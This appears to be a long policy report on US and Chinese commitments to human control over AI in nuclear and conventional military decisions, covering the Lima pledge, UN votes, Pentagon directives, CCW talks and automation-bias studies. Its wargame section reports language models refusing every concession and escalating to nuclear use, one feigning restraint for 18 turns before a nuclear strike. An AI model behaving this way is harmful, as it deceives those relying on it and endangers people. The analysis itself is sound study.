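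Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of their choices. When a model de-escalated, it reduced the level of violence without conceding anything.

Time pressure changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of those games. In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then chose a wide nuclear campaign on the next, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had forecast that its opponent would stop at conventional forces. Payne notes that the deadlines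 were part of particular scenarios, so the games can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

These results don't show how often a real government with an AI adviser would use nuclear weapons. Each model appeared only about 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so a single game can shift a percentage by about seven points. The models played leaders, but a government would be more likely to ask them for advice. The models faced no real consequences, and every game ended with a winner, which may have encouraged them to treat the crisis as a contest. Language models are also trained on many novels and strategy books in which crises get worse, so they may partly have been continuing a familiar kind of story.

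The games are better evidence of how unreliable a test can be. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in the games without a deadline would have judged it too passive to be dangerous. A military could make the same mistake if it tested an advisory system in calm conditions and then relied on it during an alert, when every decision has a deadline. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to test conditions in older models, so the result is less likely to be specific to Payne's game.

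There is less evidence on Chinese models. War on the Rocks mentions research in which DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, was among those more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises, but gives no figures. In 2025, researchers at CSIS gave DeepSeek's V3 and several Western models written foreign-policy dilemmas and found V3 comparatively willing to recommend escalation. This is a weaker test than simulating a crisis over many turns. Both findings also concern publicly available models, and either military might adapt a model heavily before using it in a command post.

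### What each government promises on its own

The United States has a broader commitment than the one it made in Lima. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. Because the promise covers "informing" the decision, it applies to the warning and advice stages too. The policy allows AI in those stages as long as a person takes part, as people did in the case of the Chinese ship.

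Congress wrote a version of this commitment into law in December 2024, a month after Lima, in the annual defence authorisation act. The act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on whether an order is genuine and the principle that a person must act to carry out the president's decision. It protects the carrying out of an order more clearly than the decision to give one. The policy has no penalty attached, but only Congress can repeal the act, whereas a president can replace a posture review alone. A stricter bill from 2023, which would have barred spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, didn't pass in that Congress.

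China's best-known nuclear commitment is its pledge, maintained since its first nuclear test in 1964, never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. For decades it also had a small arsenal, and it is thought to have stored most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. A state that planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later had little reason to rush the decision to launch, and so little reason to automate it.

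China may be moving towards what the Pentagon's annual reports on its armed forces call an early warning counterstrike, in which it would launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the first warheads landed. The reports cite new infrared satellites, large radars and silos for solid-fuel missiles, which crews can fire quickly. Most of this account comes from the United States, China's main rival, which uses it to justify its own nuclear spending, although commercial satellite images confirm that the silos exist. Chinese military writers have argued that launching on warning would be consistent with China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, since the other side would have started the war.

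Their argument holds only if the warning is true. If Chinese sensors or their software falsely reported an attack and a Chinese leader ordered retaliation, China would be using nuclear weapons first. The leader would unknowingly break China's oldest nuclear promise but still keep the Lima pledge, because a human had made the decision. A false alarm in Washington would be just as dangerous, though the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

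China isn't known to have made a public commitment on using AI for nuclear warning or advice comparable to the American one, though it has acknowledged the danger in general terms. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, quoted in War on the Rocks, Beijing warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and damage to strategic stability.

On 1 December 2025, a vote in the UN General Assembly tested how far the United States and China would go beyond Lima. The Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which concerns the use of AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). According to the United Nations, states demanded that "human control and oversight" apply to these systems, whether or not they use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. This is wider than Lima, which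 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. So Washington opposed a text that resembles its own 2022 policy in several respects, as did Britain and France. The Trump administration also voted against a separate resolution on military AI in general, so its objections went beyond the nuclear text. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and China was not among the states that opposed it or abstained.

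Britain and France had made the "informing and executing" promise themselves, which suggests that the nuclear powers objected more to other states setting rules for their command systems than to the principle. The Assembly also paired its demand with a call for the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which these governments usually resist. China's reason for abstaining is less clear, but it may have wanted to avoid publicly opposing human control while keeping its options open on warning systems. RSIS sees the resolution as a platform for further talks on the human role in these systems. The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda for its next session, in 2026, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), a research centre in California.

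The table compares the scope of the three commitments. Some entries are interpretations because none of the texts lists the steps one by one.

| Step | Where AI could enter | Lima pledge | US policy of 2022 | UN resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Filtering satellite and radar data | Not covered | Covered if critical to the decision | Arguably covered |
| Warning assessment | Estimating whether an attack is real | Not covered | Covered | Arguably covered |
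| Options | Drafting and ranking possible responses | Not covered | Covered | Arguably covered |
| Advice | Predicting the rival's next move | Not covered | Covered | Unclear |
| Order | Choosing to use the weapons | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Launch | Checking and passing on the order | Unclear | Covered | Covered |

### Does the pledge cost anything?

Critics often say the Lima pledge required no concession from either side, because neither would have given a machine the authority to launch. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, accepted that premise, saying the agreement hadn't come from concern that either country was about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The United States had made a broader promise two years before the pledge. China's Communist Party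 insists on absolute command of the armed forces, and Xi guards his authority over his generals so closely that he is unlikely to give the most important part of it to software.

This is convincing as a description of 2024 but less safe as a prediction, because automatic retaliation has a strategic attraction. A threat to retaliate may fail if the enemy thinks the leader will lose his nerve or die in the first strike, and a machine that retaliates regardless removes both doubts. Payne cites 2025 experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because the systems reduce human control.

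In a 2019 essay, the American specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an AI-based system with responses decided in advance, because new missiles were leaving the president too little time to decide. China may be more tempted by such a system, because it has far fewer warheads than the United States and more reason to fear losing its leaders and missiles in a first strike. If so, the pledge rules out something that one country or the other might want in ten or 20 years, though neither wanted it at the time.

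Sullivan presented the pledge as a baseline. He called human control over the decision "a good place to start", and in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) he stressed that the United States and China had never made the statement before. China's participation was new. Six months earlier, a US State Department official had publicly urged Beijing and Moscow to match the American, British and French promise. Beijing had now done so in narrower words, but Moscow had not. According to WUTC (2024), a US public radio station, Sullivan called the pledge an important first step towards dealing with a long-term strategic risk.

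Lima's value as a first step depends on further steps, and there was little sign of any on nuclear weapons in the two years that followed. Neither government has announced talks on AI in early warning, and neither voted for the wider principle at the UN. The general idea of human control has lasted better than its application to nuclear weapons. The Chinese readout of the September 2026 summit, quoted in War on the Rocks, includes the commitment that "AI must be kept under human control", and Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting applied a similar idea to military decisions in general. Lima may have made these phrases easier to use, though Chinese officials had used similar language about AI for years.

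The pledge may survive because it requires little of either country, but for the same reason it gives negotiators little to build on unless they can find a next step that both sides would accept. One candidate is a joint promise to keep people involved in "informing" the decision, including in judging a nuclear warning. The United States would only have to repeat what it wrote in 2022, but China would have to say something in public for the first time about how its new warning system works, while it is still building it.

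## Keeping humans involved in other military decisions

Most military decisions don't involve nuclear weapons. For these, the only promise of human involvement between the two governments is Bessent's unwritten one from Shenzhen. The Straits Times reported three wordings of it, and each would set a different rule if turned into military orders.

### One pledge in three wordings

"Any military decisions" is the broadest wording. Read literally, it covers a drone choosing between two trucks, and even software deciding which unit gets fuel first. But the person only has to be "involved", which requires very little. Bessent also spoke of decisions that AI "makes", so someone could be involved in a decision without making it.

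His remark about "major military actions" covers fewer cases but is stricter, because it rules out autonomy altogether. The remark about a "major military operation" concerns only the launch, so AI could choose every target once a person had ordered the operation to begin. Neither government is likely to start a large operation without a human order, so this version would constrain them about as little as the Lima pledge did.

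Two of the three wordings depend on the word "major", and Udinmwen pointed out that neither government has explained what it means. The size of an action is a poor guide to its consequences. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Firing two missiles would be a minor action by most standards, but a similar mistake near Taiwan could start a war.

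Four cases show how far the wordings differ. In one, a commander sends a swarm of drones into an area where he expects enemy vehicles, and the drones divide the targets among themselves and attack without further approval from him. In another, a warship's crew switches its air defences to automatic mode, which lets the system fire at incoming missiles without waiting for approval. A ship may not detect a missile skimming the waves until it is about 25 kilometres away, and a supersonic one covers that distance in roughly half a minute.

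The other two cases involve software more than weapons. In one, an officer receives a list of targets from an AI system and approves each one in a few seconds. In the other, an officer tells a group of AI agents (programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks) to disable a port's computers, and the agents decide which machines to break into and how. The entries in the table are interpretations, since there is no text to consult.

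| Case | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | AI not autonomous for "major military actions" | No "major military operation" launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarm released by a commander | Broken, unless ordering the release counts as involvement in every strike | Broken if the attack is major | Kept |
| Ship's air defence in automatic mode | Broken, unless watching with the power to stop it counts as involvement | Probably kept, because shooting down a missile is hardly major | Kept |
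| AI target list approved in seconds | Kept | Kept, because a person approves each strike | Kept |
| Cyber operation run by AI agents | Broken, unless setting the goal counts as involvement | Broken if the damage makes it major | Kept if a person gave the order |

The rule about launching an operation allows all four. Every wording allows the target list, although people may have the least idea of what they are approving in that case. The automatic air defence would probably break only the rule about "any military decisions", and neither navy could accept a strict reading of that rule, because a sailor can't approve every shot in half a minute. The two governments would have to read "involved" loosely to make that rule workable, and a loose reading would also allow the swarm and the cyber operation.

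### What the Pentagon allows

The Pentagon has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The Biden administration updated it in January 2023 as Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive uses the standard definition of an autonomous weapon and expressly includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. Under this policy, a ship's gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even if a sailor is ready to stop it.

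The directive's main rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. A commander can exercise judgment well before an attack, for example by deciding where and when to release a weapon and what kinds of target it may strike. The rule therefore doesn't require anyone to approve each strike.

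The Pentagon controls these weapons mainly through procedure, and its directive does not ban any category of them. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and a group of senior officials must approve many of them twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

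Of the four cases, only the drone swarm would need the directive's full senior review, and it could go into service once approved. The Pentagon exempts the ship's air defence from that review, as it does other weapons that an operator supervises while they protect a crewed ship or base from sudden attack. Software that only recommends targets isn't usually a weapon system, so the rules on autonomous weapons don't apply to it. The directive also expressly excludes cyber capabilities.

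These rules may soon change. Trump signed a national security memorandum in June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, 谭 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The revised version had still not appeared by late September. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a limited update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A shorter approval process would fit the administration's push for speed, but the new directive's wording will remain unknown until the Pentagon releases it. The secretary of defence can rewrite a directive without asking Congress, so the phrase about human judgment depends on the administration's support.

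Outside the directive, the Pentagon relies on softer guidance. Its 2021 memo set out six principles for responsible AI, including testing and continuous monitoring. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked officials on ten AI projects how they were applying the principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the projects said their requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered service. The office that helps teams apply the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

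The GAO looked at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the guidance, so the findings don't show that teams generally ignored it. They do suggest that a promise about human involvement made at a summit could weaken by the time it reaches a design team, particularly since the principles were never binding orders.

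### China's five characteristics

China has published no known counterpart to Directive 3000.09. The best guide to its position is a set of papers for the UN talks, which take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. China listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons in 2018. In 2022 it used almost the same list to define the "unacceptable" ones, which it wants states to prohibit:

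1. The weapon carries enough explosive, or has some other means, to kill.
2. It acts without human intervention or control during the entire task.
3. Nobody can stop it after it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The 2022 paper doesn't specify whether a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. Requiring only one would make little sense, because lethality is on the list and every missile can kill. If all five are required, it is hard to name a weapon that qualifies. A developer could then escape the ban by adding a way to call off the attack, or by freezing the software before a mission so that it can't learn. The fourth characteristic describes a weapon that is already illegal, since the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks.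 Few commanders would want a weapon that they couldn't stop and that might kill their own troops.

China classes the rest as acceptable. These weapons may be highly autonomous if they stay under human control, which in the paper means that people can suspend them at any time and use them in line with the law of war. The swarm would be acceptable if its commander could recall it, and so would the ship's air defence. The definition doesn't cover the target list or the cyber operation, because neither is a lethal weapon that acts alone.

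Beijing accepts a weapon if an operator can stop it, whereas Washington still classes that weapon as autonomous and may subject it to a senior review. Both governments would permit all four cases. Washington defines autonomous weapons more broadly but prohibits none of them, and Beijing would prohibit a class of weapons that hardly exists.

China's definition may also explain why Xi was comfortable saying in Shenzhen that AI should always remain "under human control". In Chinese diplomacy on weapons, the phrase can already cover a weapon with an off switch. If Bessent thought Xi was agreeing to involve a person in every military decision, each side could keep the pledge as it understood it and still accuse the other of breaking it.

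China has also drawn a distinction in its favour between using fully autonomous lethal weapons and developing them. In April 2018 its diplomats said they wanted a ban on use, and campaigners at the talks reported that the ban wouldn't extend to development. Under that rule, a military could have the weapons ready and decide during a war whether to obey the ban. The distinction isn't purely cynical, since research on autonomy also helps with defence and civilian uses, but the other side would still prepare to face the weapons.

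### When a person approves but doesn't decide

Every version of the pledge depends on a human noticing when the machine is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving people bad advice from a computer and seeing whether they follow it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest such test with a military theme. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China, and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could then change their answers after receiving a recommendation, which came from a human analyst in some versions and an AI system in others.

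People's reliance on AI depended on how much they knew about it. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust the AI. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, overconfidence, and whether Horowitz and Kahn had described the adviser as highly competent.

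This is a problem for armed forces, because a short training course could teach a sceptical officer just enough to become overconfident in the software. But the participants were members of the public, and their mistakes killed no one. Professional soldiers might be more careful, though they might also defer more to the software if their superiors had told them it worked.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) ran a harsher test. More than 500 people saw images of targets in a simulated drone mission, decided whether each was an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed with them, people changed their minds in about two-thirds of cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before hearing the robot to about 50 per cent afterwards, because they gave up correct judgments for random advice. The images were hard to remember and most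 participants had no military training, so these figures can't be used to predict how often an officer would give in.

In both experiments, participants formed their own view before receiving advice. Targeting software usually gives its recommendation first, because that is how the officer learns of the target. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this order by having people judge defendants' guilt with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, especially if they received it before forming a view. An officer with a ready-made target list may therefore be more vulnerable to wrong advice than Holbrook's participants were. An army could have someone assess a sample of targets without seeing the recommendations, though this would slow down a system it bought for speed.

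Real cases are harder to interpret because secrecy hides most of the details. One of the clearer cases involves the Patriot, a US air defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Advisers to the Pentagon later found that the crews worked largely automatically and that the army had trained them to trust the software. The crews were present throughout and could in principle have held fire.

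The most detailed account of people quickly approving targets chosen by AI comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, even though the army knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

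The Israeli military disputed this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, but a human approves the strike in both accounts, so either would satisfy Bessent's pledge.

US forces have aimed for high speeds too. In a 2024 study for CSET, Emelia Probasco described the 18th Airborne Corps' goal of making 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If the 20 people who used Maven in the army's demonstration shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. This might be plenty for a missile launcher in an empty field, but it's very little for a building in a city, where the officer has to know who is inside. Under the law of war, an attacker must not only identify the target but also distinguish civilians from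 combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026).

Other analysts may have studied a target for days before the last few seconds of review. Relying less on machines also does not always lead to better decisions. The *Vincennes* had an advanced combat system whose data showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew told their captain that it was descending towards the ship. The crew might have held fire if they had trusted the computer more. This is a good reason not to treat human involvement as a virtue in itself. The person needs time and independent information, and must be free to refuse. Bessent mentioned none of these conditions in the remarks Reuters reported, though its paraphrase refers to unspecified "other safeguards".

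### What each government will sign

Both governments have had several chances in talks with other countries to put a stronger commitment in writing. Their record in those talks is a better guide to what they would accept than the Shenzhen remarks are. None of the texts in the table is legally binding.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
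| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Wrote and endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Declaration at A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN experts' text on autonomous weapons, Geneva, 4 September 2026 | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |
| Mandate for further UN talks, Geneva, 21 November 2026 | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |

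Three of these come from a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, which the Netherlands began in 2023. The first summit produced a short call for responsible use that contained few demands. There, the United States also presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration.

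The Political Declaration is more specific than anything the United States and China have agreed with each other. States that endorse it agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of AI, to test systems, and to be able to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways. They also agree to train the people who use or approve AI systems, partly to reduce automation bias. The training addresses a weakness in Bessent's wording, though each state can decide how much training is enough. An early version included a promise of human control over nuclear decisions, but Washington removed that promise before the November release.

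China did not join, but Beijing rarely adopts standards written by Washington, so its absence doesn't prove that it objected to the contents. Its refusal to endorse the Seoul blueprint is slightly stronger evidence of an objection, because South Korea was the host. Like the American policy of 2022, that blueprint extended human involvement to "informing" a nuclear decision. Two months later, China accepted the much narrower Lima sentence.

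In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present at A Coruña endorsed a declaration affirming human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, Reuters reported. The United States, like China, did not. The declaration wasn't much more demanding than what the Biden administration had accepted in Seoul, so Washington's attitude to such texts had probably changed.

The UN talks are a harder test because they concern weapons directly and could lead to a treaty. A group of government experts under the CCW spent three years on a common text and adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair describes the text. Its main elements include a shared description of lethal autonomous weapons and a requirement for control and human judgment so that their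 use complies with the law of war. The US delegate praised both and said the description had "long eluded" the group.

In a long debate, many states wanted a rule of human "control", while the United States preferred "human judgment", the term in its own directive. The experts used both terms, and both are stronger than Bessent's "involved". The two governments had therefore already accepted firmer wording on autonomous weapons in Geneva than Bessent announced 11 weeks later. The Shenzhen wording adds something only in areas the CCW text doesn't cover, such as target lists and cyber operations.

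However, the Geneva text is looser than these words suggest. Italy's delegate said people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", which could include a commander releasing a swarm. Russia's delegate wanted states to decide for themselves what form control should take. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama's delegate regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment in practice.

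According to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, US and Russian diplomats made many of the changes on the last day, when they spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors. They removed a requirement that autonomous weapons behave in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and a provision under which humans would have reviewed military targets identified by AI before an attack. The Post relied on three unnamed people and on documents it had seen, and neither government answered its questions. Human Rights Watch separately blamed the same two countries for weakening the text.

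The deleted provision on reviewing targets would have given substance to a promise to keep humans in "any military decisions". Washington could have opposed it without wanting machines to decide, because requiring prior review could outlaw automatic missile defences. But its lawyers could have asked for an exception for such systems, like the one in the Pentagon's own directive. According to 谭's report, several provisions of that directive resemble the ones the diplomats deleted. This suggests that the United States objects more to being obliged to other countries to keep such safeguards than to the safeguards themselves.

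China seems to have left the arguing to others. At the September meeting, its delegate welcomed the text in a few sentences and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next step. Chinese diplomats don't appear in the published accounts of the deletions.

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted it to launch negotiations on binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). In a UN General Assembly committee the previous month, 163 states had called for negotiations, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). When the committee voted on a similar resolution in 2025, the United States was one of a handful of states to oppose it, and China abstained.

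All 128 parties to the CCW have to accept a decision, so majority support is not enough. Magnus Løvold, who followed the drafting, works for the advocacy group Lex International and wants a treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), he writes that at about two in the morning on the final night, the draft would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The experts now have until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

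Accounts of the US role differ. Løvold blames both Washington and Moscow for weakening the text. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* relays a Guardian report in which diplomats said that the Russians had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for a way to reach agreement. Both accounts could be true. The United States didn't want binding rules, and RBC-Ukraine, drawing on the same Guardian report, mentions a US proposal to spend five years on the matter. But because Moscow openly refused, Washington never had to cast the only veto.

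The US delegation also told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week. This makes the delegation a second American source, besides Bessent, saying that the presidents' conversation touched on weapons. China isn't reported to have made a similar statement in Geneva. The US delegation could have offered to write the presidents' understanding into the mandate, which would have let 126 other parties hold both countries to it, but it held back from a binding treaty.

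China appeared more willing after the conference, since Antena 3 lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. China gave up little by being open while Russia was refusing to negotiate. It would also give up little under a treaty that adopted its definition, since the prohibition would apply to almost no weapons. The experts will have to decide by 2028 which weapons, if any, to prohibit, and China's answer will depend on whether it still insists on all five characteristics.

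## What both militaries are building

Diplomats chose wording loose enough for both armed forces to accept, so whether it restrains either of them depends on what they are buying. The Pentagon publishes a good deal about its plans, partly because it has to ask Congress for the money. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes much less, so outsiders piece its plans together from purchase notices, parades and the writings of its officers.

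### An American strategy built on speed

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He judged moving too slowly to be more dangerous than using AI with "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend, so Hegseth was prepared to field systems before engineers had settled whether they would behave as intended.

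The strategy relies on seven projects. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". GenAI.mil gives commercial models to the department's three million staff. Agent Network comes closest to the subject of the Shenzhen pledge. Its developers are building AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

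Several of Hegseth's orders leave less time for checking AI systems. He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and he set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. On paper, that power could extend to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In the unclassified text, Hegseth mentioned neither the directive nor human judgment over the use of force. The directive stayed in force, so the omission changed no rule, but it suggests where his priorities lay.

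A memo like this is better evidence of what a defence secretary wants than of what his department will achieve. The budget is a better test of how serious the Pentagon is. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for close to $74 billion for drones and counter-drone systems in the fiscal year that began in October, including about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). Inside Government Contracts also reported that the group had previously received roughly $226 million, so its funding would grow about 240-fold.

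Congress may never approve most of this money. The administration put $53.6 billion for drones, probably the same money, into a $350 billion package it hoped to pass through reconciliation, which lets a majority party approve spending without the other party's votes. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take over in January, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). In late November, Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

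Even so, few in Congress seem to want less spending on drones. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended about $92 billion more than the administration had sought in regular funding, for areas that include drones. Its members objected mainly to the funding method, complaining that almost a year after Congress passed an earlier one-off package, the Pentagon had committed only half of it.

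### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, six days after Trump received Xi at the White House, Hegseth announced that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would build autonomous and robotic systems and supply them to the whole military, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The United States has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of task, and last added one in 2019. The new command would also have "service-like authorities", MeriTalk reported, which suggests it would hold some of the powers over equipment and personnel that normally belong to the army, navy and air force.

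On 30 November, the officials planning the command set a timetable to send Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They describe its mission as integrating the armed forces and industry to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems at scale. The mission statement includes nothing about human control, but a one-page planning memo would be an unlikely place to cover it.

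Congress must change the law to create a new combatant command. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved the idea in its version of the annual defence policy bill, DefenseScoop reported in June in *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). The Air & Space Forces Association, which supports those two services, opposed the command in *AFA Opposes Proposed Robotic and Autonomous Command* (2026), arguing that it would complicate how every service develops and uses uncrewed systems. By early December the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee had also signalled doubts, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The start-up money was also meant to come from reconciliation, Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous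 command*.

The Pentagon can do a good part of this without a new law. Its planners wrote in the November memo that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* already puts the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the counter-drone task force under one office. Only the secretary and his deputy outrank that office on purchases within its portfolio, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar*. Congress is therefore deciding the command's rank and permanence more than whether the work goes ahead.

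The Pentagon is offering prizes worth up to $100 million to companies that can build the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. A commander would state the desired effects, limits and priorities in plain language, and the software would turn them into tasks for each machine. The officials behind it say operators will keep a clear grasp of what the system is doing and why, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. That may be true of a fleet of five, but an operator directing 200 vehicles would give general orders and have little involvement in individual attacks.

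The war with Iran strengthened the case for these programmes in Washington. US forces used Maven to choose targets and, for the first time in combat, fired LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed. Each LUCAS cost about $35,000. Hegseth told Congress in April that the military had to learn from Ukraine and Iran how to use drones in large numbers and defeat an adversary's drones, DefenseScoop reported. Senators on the appropriations committee concluded from the year's fighting that the Pentagon was too slow to buy new technology. The false report about the Chinese ship, which came out of the same war, doesn't seem to have slowed any purchase.

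### The contract terms the Pentagon refused

Early in 2026 the Pentagon had a chance to accept a written limit on autonomous weapons from Anthropic, an American company whose Claude model was already part of Maven. Anthropic was willing to let the armed forces use Claude for most purposes, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He didn't oppose weapons that keep a person in the process, or rule out full autonomy permanently.

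Pentagon officials said they had no plans to use Claude for either purpose, but they objected to a private supplier deciding which lawful operations its software could support. Hegseth's January memo had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract within 180 days, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken his rule within weeks.

On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might expose US systems to sabotage or spying. US newspapers reported that the military still used Claude in the opening strikes because removing it from Maven would take months. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts and began removing its tools, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for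 Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

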